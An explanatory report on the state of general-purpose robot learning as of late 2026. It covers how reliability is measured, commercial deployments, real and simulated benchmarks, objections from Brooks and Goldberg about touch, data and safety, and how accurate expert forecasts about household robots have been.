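0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

A robot that gets 99% of its steps right therefore completes only 61% of chores. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, the chance of an unrepaired mistake at each step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes 95% of chores.

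It also takes a lot of testing to show that a robot is this reliable. A robot with success rate p gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability pⁿ. To support a claim with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that a robot at the claimed rate would have only a 5% chance of a perfect run:

pⁿ = 0.05

Showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if the robot fails once. EXPO-FT succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on each of its tasks, which supports a claim of only about 90% reliability per task. RL-100's 1,000 successes in a row support about 99.7%, averaged over its mix of tasks. These figures apply only to conditions like those in the test, so even 3,000 perfect folds under one lamp wouldn't show how reliably the robot folds under different lighting.

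### Laundry, parcels and car parts

A robot doing commercial work can complete thousands of trials quickly. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes accounts by two partners that run the company's π0.6 model on their own robots. Weave folds customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra packs online orders in warehouses. Ultra's robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* attributes two more figures to Sergey Levine: 92% autonomy for the laundry robot and 165 items an hour for the packing robot.

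Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time, so 92% autonomy means about 38 minutes of human control over eight hours. Ultra's 96.4% would mean about 17 minutes if Ultra measures autonomy the same way. In theory, one person could look after 12 robots at 92% autonomy and 27 at 96.4%, if no two robots needed help at once. Such robots could be commercially useful long before they reach 99.9% autonomy.

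But measuring autonomy by time can hide frequent failures. At 165 items an hour, a robot handles 1,320 items in an eight-hour shift. If each rescue took 30 seconds, 17 minutes of help would mean about 35 rescues, or one for every 38 items.

Both partners used models adapted by supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation, even though Physical Intelligence had published its RL-trained π∗0.6 three months earlier. Adding Weave's own data to pretraining halved the number of interventions per load. The partners' results therefore support imitation with human backup but don't show what RL would add. RL-trained policies that work from camera or 3D images have shorter public records. For example, π∗0.6 made espresso for 13 hours, and the RL-100 robot made juice in a shopping mall for seven hours.

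The humanoid Figure 02 has a longer record. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that it worked for about 1,250 hours during a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. It placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, about one every 50 seconds. That is 30 times as many trials as are needed to support a claim of 99.9% reliability, but the report doesn't give the number of failures or interventions, or say whether the robot's training included RL. BMW installed extra safety barriers, so the robot worked in a more controlled space than a home.

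Companies selling home robots openly rely on remote human help. Weave's Isaac 0 costs about $8,000 and takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold laundry, while remote specialists correct its mistakes (Jungco, 2026, *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*). The robotics company 1X is taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid, NEO, and plans to start US deliveries in 2026. Owners will be able to schedule remote supervision for tasks the robot doesn't know. Salvador notes that these are company plans, not evidence of widespread use. Figure counted failures in its test in 30 unfamiliar homes, where Helix 2.5 completed 56% of chores.

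### Unfamiliar tasks on real robots

Companies choose which jobs their robots do and which figures to publish, so shared tests allow a fairer comparison. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 comparisons run in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. At each site, an operator made up a task using whatever objects were there. Two models then attempted it in turn on the same robot, and the operator didn't know which was which.

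None of the eight models succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category of task, such as picking things up or handling cloth. Across all the models, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. Three of the models were general-purpose AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra. In 901 direct comparisons with vision-language-action models (VLAs), the general-purpose models got further 394 times and the VLAs 265 times, with the rest tied.

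Nguyen and colleagues also tested the VLAs on 20 fixed tasks after training them on 100 demonstrations of each, recorded with the same robot and in the same place as the test. π0.5 succeeded in 84% of attempts with a single research arm and 93.6% with a two-armed robot. Training probably explains much of the gap between these results and those on the improvised tasks, but it may not explain all of it because the tasks were different. The Unitree G1 humanoid failed every attempt at its five tasks after the same amount of training. All of this training was imitation, so the experiment doesn't show how much RL practice would have helped.

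Other shared tests are harder to interpret. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) introduced a similar system of blind comparisons at seven academic institutions. DreamZero came first in a ranking of 15 RoboArena policies included in *AnyRank* (2026), but a policy can rank first and still be unreliable. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, DreamZero completed only 4.85% of tasks, even under conditions like those in its training.

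*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced an online service for testing models on real robots. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge* lists the model DM0 at 37.3% in February 2026, about twice π0.5's score. In July, *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on 18 other real-world tasks, such as plugging in a charger and hanging up mugs. DM0 failed all 180 attempts, often because its control signals were unstable, while π0.5 succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts. People controlling the same robots succeeded every time, so the hardware was capable of the tasks.

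NVIDIA runs another benchmark, RoboLab, entirely in simulation. It reports that RoboLab's rankings agree closely with RoboArena's. Because π0.5 has taken so many of these tests, its scores show how much a success rate depends on the test:

| Test | Setting | π0.5 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboColosseum, two-armed robot | Real, autumn 2026, after 100 demonstrations per task | 93.6% | 93.6% |
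| RoboLab | Simulated, December 2026 | 28.0% | 86.0% |
| RoboChallenge Table30 | Real, February 2026 | 17.7% | 37.3% |
| RoboDojo | Real, July 2026 | 12.8% | 12.8% |

### Rapid progress on simulated chores

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated robot must do whole household tasks, which can involve searching several rooms, opening containers and cooking. The 2026 edition had 100 tasks, with 200 human demonstrations of each. People took almost six minutes per task on average.

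The winning team in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed 12.4% of attempts at 50 tasks, according to the competition's *Challenge Leaderboard*. In 2026, the winner completed 48.2% of attempts at 100 tasks, including the original 50, despite a stricter time limit. The runners-up, He, Ye and colleagues (2026), completed 41.2% and report both 2026 results in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*. In their own tests, their system completed 38.1% of attempts at the original 50 tasks, so easier new tasks don't fully explain the improvement. They trained the system by imitation, starting from a model that predicts future video together with the robot's actions.

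Progress on RoboDojo's simulated tasks has been even faster. The best average score for a specialised policy was 8.8% in early July 2026, 14.9% a month later (*XPolicyLab*, 2026), and 19.3% by September in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. In November, the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) listed GO-3 Nano Preview at 76% on precision tasks, up from a best score of 12% in July. Experts driving the simulated robot had scored 64% on those tasks. On long tasks, GO-3 Nano Preview reached 53.5%, below the experts' 74%.

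July's real-robot scores may therefore already be out of date, though progress in simulation may not fully carry over to real robots. Chen and colleagues found that rankings in simulation only partly matched those on real robots. They attribute some of the difference to delays, calibration errors and unstable contact on the physical robots.

### Changing the light, the layout or the wording

A high score can also depend on the test scene looking like the training scenes. Many policies now succeed more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes the tasks in seven ways, including the lighting, the camera position and the wording of the instruction. *DIVA* (2026) counts 10,030 variants. The official rules allow models to train only on the original scenes.

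*ΔWAM* (2026) reports these results for a single trained policy:

| What changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.2% |
| Robot's starting pose | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 86.8% |
| Camera position | 60.9% |
| Arrangement of objects | 58.4% |

Moving the camera changes where every object appears in the image, and rearranging the objects changes where the arm has to go, while a change in lighting does neither. The pattern is more extreme in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where new lighting lowered one policy's success rate by 1.6 percentage points but moving the camera lowered it to 9.8%. Some models do much better. In the same comparison, π0.5 averaged 84.6% over all the changes.

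Homes often combine several of these changes. In part of RoboDojo's simulation, Chen and colleagues varied the background, lighting and objects together and added up to 25 pieces of clutter. On a 100-point scale that gives credit for partial progress, π0.5's score fell from 20.9 to 5.8, and another leading policy's score fell from 22.0 to 1.6.

Fine-tuning can produce a high score without much understanding of instructions. In *GR00T N1.6*, the robotics club ETHRC tested an NVIDIA model by having a simulated robot pick up a drinks can. Without task-specific training, the model failed all 20 attempts. A version fine-tuned on Google's recordings of the same kind of robot succeeded in all 20. The recordings came from a real robot, so the skill transferred from real images to simulated ones. However, the fine-tuned model failed all 10 attempts to open a drawer, although NVIDIA reports a 44% success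 rate on that task over 200 attempts.

When testers told the fine-tuned model "don't pick the coke can", it picked up the can anyway in 70% of attempts. It still needed some instruction, and failed every time without one. When they asked it to move the gripper to each corner of the workspace, it reliably reached only the bottom right, the only corner in its training data. A household robot that handled "don't" this way would be dangerous even if it picked things up reliably.

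### How the rules change a score

Measured reliability depends heavily on whether partial progress counts. On RoboColosseum's laptop task, π0.5 got the lid at least nearly closed in all 25 attempts but fully closed it in only 17, so it scored 92% for progress and 68% for success. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the ninth-placed system, described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), completed 27.3% of attempts but scored 44.6% with partial credit. Partial credit helps researchers see whether a weak policy is improving, but a partly finished task may be of little use to a robot's owner.

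Whether a robot passes also depends on the time limit. BEHAVIOR allowed twice the average human time in 2025 and one and a half times in 2026. A robot that took nine minutes on a chore that takes people five on average would have met the first limit but not the second.

Organisers also have to decide how to count attempts that never finish. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit to an attempt that an operator stopped to prevent damage. When they ended one model's microwave test after nine attempts for safety reasons, they counted the remaining 16 as failures. The BEHAVIOR Challenge counts a lost network connection as a failure if three tries at reconnecting don't work.

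Choosing the best of several attempts can nearly double a robot's score. The system built by He and colleagues completed 40.9% of tasks in their own tests. When they took the best result for each starting scene from all their earlier runs, which used various settings, the figure was 79.5%. A company that picked its videos this way could show success in four scenes out of five with a robot that normally succeeds in two out of five. The gap also suggests that the system can already do many of the chores it fails, but not consistently.

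Judges can also bias the results. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), one of the researchers scored each attempt knowing which method had produced it, and could give half a point for partial success. RoboDojo used three judges who didn't know which policy they were watching.

A robot's reported reliability depends on how human help is counted. Suppose a robot handles 100 orders in 50 minutes. It packs 90 alone, packs eight more with 15 seconds of help each from a remote operator, and fails on two. Its success rate is 90% without help and 98% with it. It is also autonomous 96% of the time, because the operator controls it for only two of the 50 minutes. All three figures are accurate, but only the 90% can be compared with results from a test that counts every intervention as a failure.

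## Which obstacles might more training not remove?

More training can't make a robot's fingers last longer or make a heavy robot harmless when it falls on someone. It is less clear whether training can make up for a missing sense of touch, or whether anyone can collect enough data for a general robot. Some of these objections apply to using cameras as the only sense, some to reinforcement learning (RL), and some to human-shaped bodies. For example, a robot with wheels, two arms and touch-sensitive grippers could learn by RL without relying on legs or on cameras alone.

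### What cameras leave out

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that companies training humanoids on video are collecting the wrong data. He was thinking particularly of Figure and Tesla, which both planned to teach robots from recordings of people doing chores. Brooks has built robots including the Roomba vacuum cleaner and factory arms, and his current company sells wheeled robots to warehouses.

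He says that before end-to-end learning succeeded in speech recognition, image labelling and language models, engineers had put the raw signal into a form that suited learning. Speech software, for instance, splits sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a listener needs. People had long experience of recording and transmitting sound, pictures and text, but they have no comparable way to record touch and play it back.

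Brooks thinks this matters because skilled hands depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure-sensitive receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After her fingertips are numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. A video of her first attempt would show a robot how her fingers moved, but not the forces that guided them.

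The match test shows how much the woman relied on touch, but not that lighting a match requires it. She still lit the match with numb fingertips, though all her practice had been with feeling in them. One reader replied to Brooks with the example of a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag's inner pocket and find the right object unseen. He also told another reader that he wasn't arguing about speed and meant that current approaches won't learn the tasks at all, which is an easier claim to test.

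### Moravec's paradox and the robot Olympics

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa. Computers could play good chess decades before a robot could reliably pick up the pieces. Humanoids that can do a backflip may still struggle to climb stairs or grab a glass of water (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, two robots ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's world record, but according to SBS they stopped by slamming into a thick mat beyond the finish line. After an earlier running record, Brooks told Scientific American that people see a machine do one thing well and wrongly assume it has a person's general competence.

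Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) partly attributes the paradox to evolution, which made people so good at handling objects that they don't notice the difficulty. People also can't put these skills into words, so programmers can't write them down and web text doesn't contain them. If this is right, the paradox results from a shortage of data, and the right data could remove this obstacle.

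Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, had proposed a good test three months earlier. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025) sets 15 household tasks in five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. Holson chose tasks he thought would require new techniques, because robots learning from demonstrations typically had no sense of touch, no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, and a precision of only 1–3 centimetres. Brooks quoted and agreed with this list of limits in his essay. Entrants had to submit an uncut, real-time video of a robot working by itself, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

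Physical Intelligence entered a model based on π0.6, which it fine-tuned on less than nine hours of data for most tasks. These were its best results in each event:

| Event | Hardest task completed | Problem with the gold task |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Gold: go through a self-closing door | None |
| Laundry | Silver: turn a sock inside out | Gripper too wide for a shirt sleeve |
| Tools | Gold: open a lock with a key | None, though the robot picked the key up from a table |
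| Fingertips | Silver: use a dog-waste bag | Could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules |
| Wet work | Gold: wash a greasy pan | None |

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* counts 11 of the 15 tasks as done. Holson had expected the hardest to take a year or more. He had also assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would need force sensors, but when he visited the company, he learned that its robots have none. Each wrist camera sits close enough to the gripper to show how far the rubber fingertips bend or how deeply the knife presses into the bread. The model can use these images to estimate force roughly when it handles soft things. This should help less when hard surfaces meet, because they barely bend, and not at all inside Brooks's pocket, where the camera can't see the fingertips.

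These results are strong evidence that robots can learn dexterous work from cameras. But the average success rate was only 52%, and Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a new sock might make the robot fail. Pretraining on robot data was essential, since a vision-language model fine-tuned on the same tasks without it never succeeded. Physical Intelligence didn't use RL here to improve reliability, so the results support imitation but don't show how much practice would add.

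They also offer little support for building humanoids. The robots had simple two-finger grippers, and some did not move around. If a gripper can make a sandwich, fewer household jobs need a human-like hand than humanoid companies suggest.

Holson has since published a harder set of tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail and sorting five playing cards while holding them. Catching and hammering require speed, unlike any of the original tasks. No one has yet claimed one version of the key task either, in which the robot must take the key in one hand and use it without the other. A person does this by feeling the key turn between their fingers.

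### Could reinforcement learning make use of touch?

Figure, one of the companies Brooks criticised, has since added touch sensors to its robots, but Holson says that touch sensors are still much worse than cameras, and more delicate and expensive. Brooks points to a promising way of collecting touch data, developed at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand mounted about ten centimetres away, and moves the robot's fingers with their own. The system records what the robot hand touches, while the wearer feels some of the resistance at the joints.

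The shortage of touch recordings is mainly a problem for imitation, which depends on a record of what the person did. RL can work without that record, because a robot with touch sensors can collect its own touch data as it tries different amounts of pressure and learns which ones succeed. Even a robot with only cameras can find a useful force by trial and error. One learned to press an Ethernet connector against its port and wiggle it. But trial and error wears out touch sensors, which are among the most fragile parts of the hand.

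Brooks also objects that RL teaches a policy to turn current sensor readings directly into an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. This is a reasonable criticism of a policy with no memory, but imitation learning, which many humanoids use, can also produce such a policy. RL doesn't prevent a policy from having a memory or receiving a plan. OpenAI's cube-turning hand had a memory in 2019, and π0.7 works from step-by-step instructions and pictures of the next goal. Memories are also getting longer. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model, RoboTTT, that uses about 1,000 times as much context as earlier leading robot policies.

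### Is robotics 100,000 years short of data?

Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but questions how soon. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest dataset of robot movements reported at the time contained about one year of data and had taken almost a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as the vision-language model was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

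The language side of the calculation is plausible. A token is a word or part of a word, and someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would get through about 175 million tokens a year. According to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), the largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. At that pace, reading 20 trillion tokens would take about 114,000 years.

The robot side has changed a great deal. A year of continuous recording is 8,760 hours, which gives these totals:

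| Dataset | Hours | Years | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's 2025 figure for robots | About 8,800 | 1 | 100,000 times |
| Xiaomi Robotics, own robots in real homes | 7,200 | 0.8 | 120,000 times |
| Generalist AI, people wearing recording devices | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 times |
| NVIDIA, video of people with head and hand tracking | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 times |

The Generalist AI figure comes from *GEN-1* (2026), the company's announcement of its April model. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) describes the NVIDIA collection, a tenth of which the company released in November. Counts depend heavily on which data are included. In August, QbitAI's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026) cited an estimate of about 500,000 hours of high-quality data worldwide, no more than Generalist AI alone reported having.

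If recordings of people count, the gap has shrunk by a factor of more than 100 in a little over a year. But 100,000 years may be the wrong target. Potter puts the training data of GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT, at about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 1,700 years of reading. NVIDIA's million hours is about a fifteenth of that. Figure adds about 1,800 years of raw video a year to its Index dataset, which at that pace would pass GPT-3's total in about a year and reach 100,000 years in about 56. However, an hour of reading and an hour of folding don't contain the same information, so matching GPT-3's total wouldn't guarantee an equivalent model for robots.

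Goldberg doubted that recordings of people would suffice because, he wrote, nobody could recover hand movements from ordinary video precisely enough, and he didn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future. The evidence since then suggests he was too pessimistic. Joy Future Academy's *ZimaBlue* (2026) trained a model on more than 120,000 hours of video of people and robots, then on robot movements. In tests without task-specific training, its success rate on real robots was 77.8%, compared with 36.1% for a version trained only on data from the robot it would control. New recordings also often track the hands directly, which makes the movements easier to transfer to robots. But, as O'Shei points out, images of hands don't capture touch or the forces at a robot's joints, so collecting more video doesn't answer Brooks's objection.

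Generalist AI goes further and declares that robotics is "No Longer Limited By Data". Its strongest evidence is that GEN-1 used no robot data in pretraining and then needed only about an hour of it per task. Average success on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones was 99%, against 64% for the previous model and 19% for one without pretraining. The system also learned from its own practice by RL, so pretraining on recordings of people doesn't fully explain these results. The company adds that some other tasks did not reach 99%. Data may no longer be the obstacle for tasks like folding boxes, but it could still be one for a robot that has to cope with any home, since Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data.

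#### Goldberg's way round the gap

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose and letting them collect data on the job. To make them reliable enough, he would combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". A learned network might choose where to grip a parcel, while conventional software calculates the joint angles and plans a collision-free path. Customers would pay for the work, and the recordings would improve the robot, which would gradually move on to related jobs.

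Goldberg's two examples are the robot taxi company Waymo and Ambi Robotics, a parcel-sorting company he co-founded. In four years, Ambi's machines sorted over 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data, which is about 520 parcels an hour per machine. Goldberg says the machines drop a parcel a few times an hour, so they succeed more than 99% of the time, and people help with the rest.

The plan's weakness is that robots doing one job don't collect the variety of data that Goldberg himself says a general robot needs. Ambi's 22 years of experience far exceed the robot dataset in his original calculation, but nearly all of it involves parcels. The plan would work better with robots in many different jobs. China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to China Youth Daily's *具身智能训练场 机器人“上课”忙* (2026). If each did varied work for eight hours a day and saved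 the recordings, they would produce about 13,000 years of data a year and close the gap in seven or eight years. The difficulty is no longer manufacturing enough robots but finding them useful and varied work that they can already do.

Companies can also start with end-to-end models instead of conventional engineering. With remote human help, these models already fold laundry and pack orders for paying customers. Whichever design a company chooses, the recordings include both successes and failures, which RL needs.

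### Hands, cost and batteries

More training can't make a robot's hand more durable. Brooks says that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, which is why most robots still use two-finger grippers or suction cups. The tendons in OpenAI's cube-turning hand also kept failing. RL makes this problem worse, because thousands of practice attempts wear out the hand before it does any useful work. Starting from a pretrained model or practising with a cheap gripper helps, so durability is a much stronger objection to humanoid hands than to robot learning in general.

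Cost is another objection to the hardware. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that robots may be about four times as large as they need to be, which might eventually allow a fourfold cut in price, far less than the exponential gains in computing. But robots may not need to get exponentially cheaper. If a $20,000 humanoid such as 1X's NEO worked 2,000 hours a year for three years, the purchase price would come to about $3.30 an hour. Repairs and human supervision could easily cost more than that, but better training can reduce the supervision.

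Batteries also limit how long a mobile robot can work. At a demonstration in Greece, humanoids occasionally froze until someone changed the battery, according to AP News' *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia* (2025). This is a nuisance for a robot that walks around a warehouse, but an arm that plugs into the wall doesn't have the problem.

### A heavy robot that falls or experiments

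Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. Humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors, and when one falls, its legs can swing fast enough to cause serious injury. Small humanoids seem safe, but the danger grows quickly with size. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth makes it eight times as heavy, and Brooks estimates that its movements then involve at least eight times the energy. In a simple fall, the robot also drops twice as far, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy.

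RL can make falls rarer, but it can't stop a two-legged robot from collapsing when the power fails. Holson therefore prefers what he calls centaur robots, with arms and a head on a wheeled base. Companies can also keep people away from the robots. A commenter speaking for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied to Brooks that industry already accepts separating robots from workers, and that the company had a 24-month plan for a robot safe enough to leave its enclosure. Separation won't work in a home, where the robot might have to help someone out of bed.

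These risks also restrict data collection. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, say that hardware and safety limits confine remote-controlled humanoids to laboratories, so they recorded people in ordinary places. These recordings work for imitation, but RL needs the robot itself to act and to try movements that may turn out badly.

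Suppose such an experiment injures someone once in a million attempts. A fleet of 10,000 household robots, each making 20 attempts a day, would injure someone about every five days. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was that low, a company would need about three million attempts without an injury. It would do better to let robots practise in simulators or fenced-off rooms, limit their force with conventional software, and send them into homes with a fixed policy. But the robots then couldn't experiment with problems that arise only in a particular home.

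Greater skill can also create new risks. Generalist AI reports that GEN-1 learned to improvise during pretraining, such as by shaking a bag to settle an object inside it or reaching for something that was falling. The company considers this useful for recovering from mistakes but also a possible liability, because a robot also has to learn what not to do. A robot that helpfully reaches for a falling spoon might also reach for a falling kitchen knife, which could be dangerous with a child nearby.

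## What have experts predicted, and how accurate were they?

In September 2025, Sergey Levine gave five years as his median estimate for a robot that can run a household. Later that year, forecasting sites gave dates between about 2030 and 2032 for something similar. Rodney Brooks doesn't expect an affordable robot that can even get around most American homes before 2035. Past forecasts about robots have been too optimistic in some cases and too pessimistic in others. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about how soon robots would handle laundry and LEGO, but robots became fast runners about two years sooner than the researchers expected.

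### Levine's two dates

Levine gave his estimate reluctantly, after Patel had asked for a year several times and then asked whether it was more than five years but less than ten. Levine answered, "I think five is a good median." He had already said he prefers to think about an earlier date, when robots are useful enough to work for real customers and start learning from the job. He called "single-digit years" very realistic for that and hoped it would take only one or two.

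Levine's forecast for the earlier date has arguably come true. Within a year, Physical Intelligence's model was folding customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, with people in control about 8% of the time. Levine had described the milestone as a robot doing a job that people want done, competently enough to do it for real. The forecast was fairly safe, because his own company could choose the job, and a narrower job is easier to start with. Its accuracy is therefore only weak evidence for the 2030 forecast, which requires a robot to do whatever the household needs.

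Levine's reasoning sounds more hopeful than a median estimate should, since a median date is as likely to prove too early as too late. He thought a single-digit number of years was reasonable if researchers were "a bit lucky and everything kind of goes as planned". He didn't accept Patel's suggestion that robots would be doing most blue-collar work by then, saying he couldn't estimate the share. He expected people and robots to work together, with the robots gradually taking on more. As a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, he benefits if investors expect general robots soon, but he also sees the company's results before outsiders do.

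### Betting on a household robot

Levine's forecast will be hard to score, because he didn't specify how many mistakes the robot could make or how much help it could have. Forecasting sites try to avoid this problem with *resolution criteria*, which are rules set in advance for what counts as a yes. In October 2025, 53 forecasters on Metaculus (2024) had a median forecast of August 2032 for "a reliable and general household robot". The middle half of their forecast ran from April 2029 to June 2038, so they saw about a one-in-four chance that it would take longer than that.

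In December 2025, traders in the play-money market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* put the chance of such a robot before 2030 at 49%. The Metaculus dates imply only about 30% by the same deadline. The market's criteria allow the robot to be developed "anywhere in the world", so one well-documented prototype might count even if almost no household had one. Neither the traders nor the Metaculus forecasters have much at stake beyond points and reputation.

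Another question, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), covers sales for domestic tasks before 2031. Its 23 forecasters expected 3.47 million, which looks high. China shipped just over 40,000 humanoids for all purposes in the first half of 2026, so perhaps 80,000 over the full year. The total for 2026 to 2030 would be about 2.5 million if annual shipments doubled every year, or about 840,000 if they grew by 38% a year. SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, a rate that Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, considers very high for any complex technology. Other countries will add to China's output, but many of the robots will go to factories and laboratories. Brooks also cites the head of a humanoid company who expects humanoids to be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about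 13 million robots.

### How Brooks grades himself

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most use the form "no earlier than" a given year. He predicted that a robot able to navigate "just about any US home", including its steps and clutter, would not be demonstrated in a laboratory before 2026, sold as an expensive product before 2030 or sold as an affordable one before 2035. He expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040.

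In January 2026, Brooks judged that his 2018 predictions had held up well but been slightly too optimistic overall. That July, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared two of the robot predictions correct 18 months early. He was confident that before 2028 no robot on the market would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none would carry parcels from a van to inside the front door.

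These results count against anyone who promised such robots by the early 2020s. But a "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the robot arrives before the given date, so someone who knew nothing about robots could have written "no earlier than 2100" for every kind and been right so far. A better test of Brooks's predictions is whether the robots arrive soon after his dates, and he thinks several won't.

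He also grades his own predictions. He uses the phrase "hemming and hawing" for cases where a prediction seems to have failed but people are secretly doing part of the work. For example, he doesn't regard Waymo's taxis as truly driverless, since remote staff can tell them what to do. This is reasonable, because companies had promised cars that needed no such help, but it could let him count a prediction as correct when a neutral judge might not. However, when he graded his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028, he accepted Waymo's taxis as driverless, and the prediction still held.

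His newest robot prediction, that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036," will be harder to grade because people could disagree about what counts as pathetic. He expects this mainly because robots lack a good sense of touch, but he also says dexterity may improve markedly in the meantime.

Brooks can be too dismissive of current robots. In January 2026, he wrote that humanoid companies' robots had not demonstrated any practical work, although Figure's had by then placed more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant. In July, he complained that the "homes" in humanoid videos were movie sets. Two months later, Figure tested its robot in 30 rented homes. That test doesn't refute his prediction about getting around a home, since it covered tasks with towels, toys and beds. Brooks has a commercial interest, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots. He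 also knows homes well, because another company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in them.

### Laundry, LEGO and a 5 km race

The research group AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers about the same milestones for a decade, so its surveys are unusually useful for checking forecasts about robots. The first survey had 352 respondents, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The next two surveys had 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions stayed nearly identical. A fourth survey, in December 2024, had more than 1,000.

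In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers estimated when each milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore be feasible before anyone demonstrates it. The last column of the table shows the wait they expected divided by the wait so far, and a figure above 1 means that robots beat the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own AI scenario in a similar way in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later revised that figure to about 75%.

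| Milestone | Median forecast from 2016 | Position in December 2026 | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 5.6 years (early 2022) | Robots fold for paying customers, but slowly | About 0.5 at most |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, using non-specialised robot hardware | 8.4 years (late 2024) | No public demonstration | 0.8 at most |
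| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 11.8 years (spring 2028) | A robot kept up a faster pace for a half-marathon in April 2026 | 1.2 |

The race is the easiest to judge because the result depends only on time. In April 2025, the winner of Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids took 2 hours and 40 minutes, or about 38 minutes per 5 km. A year later, a robot built by the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, or just under 12 minutes per 5 km. No person has run 5 km in less than 12½ minutes. A robot that can hold this pace for 21 km can presumably hold it for 5 km, the distance in the survey, though this wasn't a head-to-head race over that distance. Someone extrapolating from the 2025 race would probably have expected this progress to take much longer.

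Robots can now fold clothes, a few years later than forecast, but the laundry question also required them to work as fast as a shop assistant. Weave's home robot takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold laundry and gets remote help with its mistakes. A shop assistant can fold a T-shirt in well under a minute. The question was about what a top laboratory could do within a year, so one could argue that shop speed is already feasible, but even then the forecast was years too early.

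The LEGO prediction also depends on how "any" is read. A robot that can build a ten-brick house satisfies a loose reading, but "any LEGO set" includes sets with thousands of pieces, some of them tiny or flexible. Matching kindergarteners at LEGO is an easier target, yet in October 2025 the median forecast among 219 Metaculus forecasters was still that a machine would do it in March 2027. The lower end of their range was April 2025, six months earlier, so some had probably not updated their forecasts for a while.

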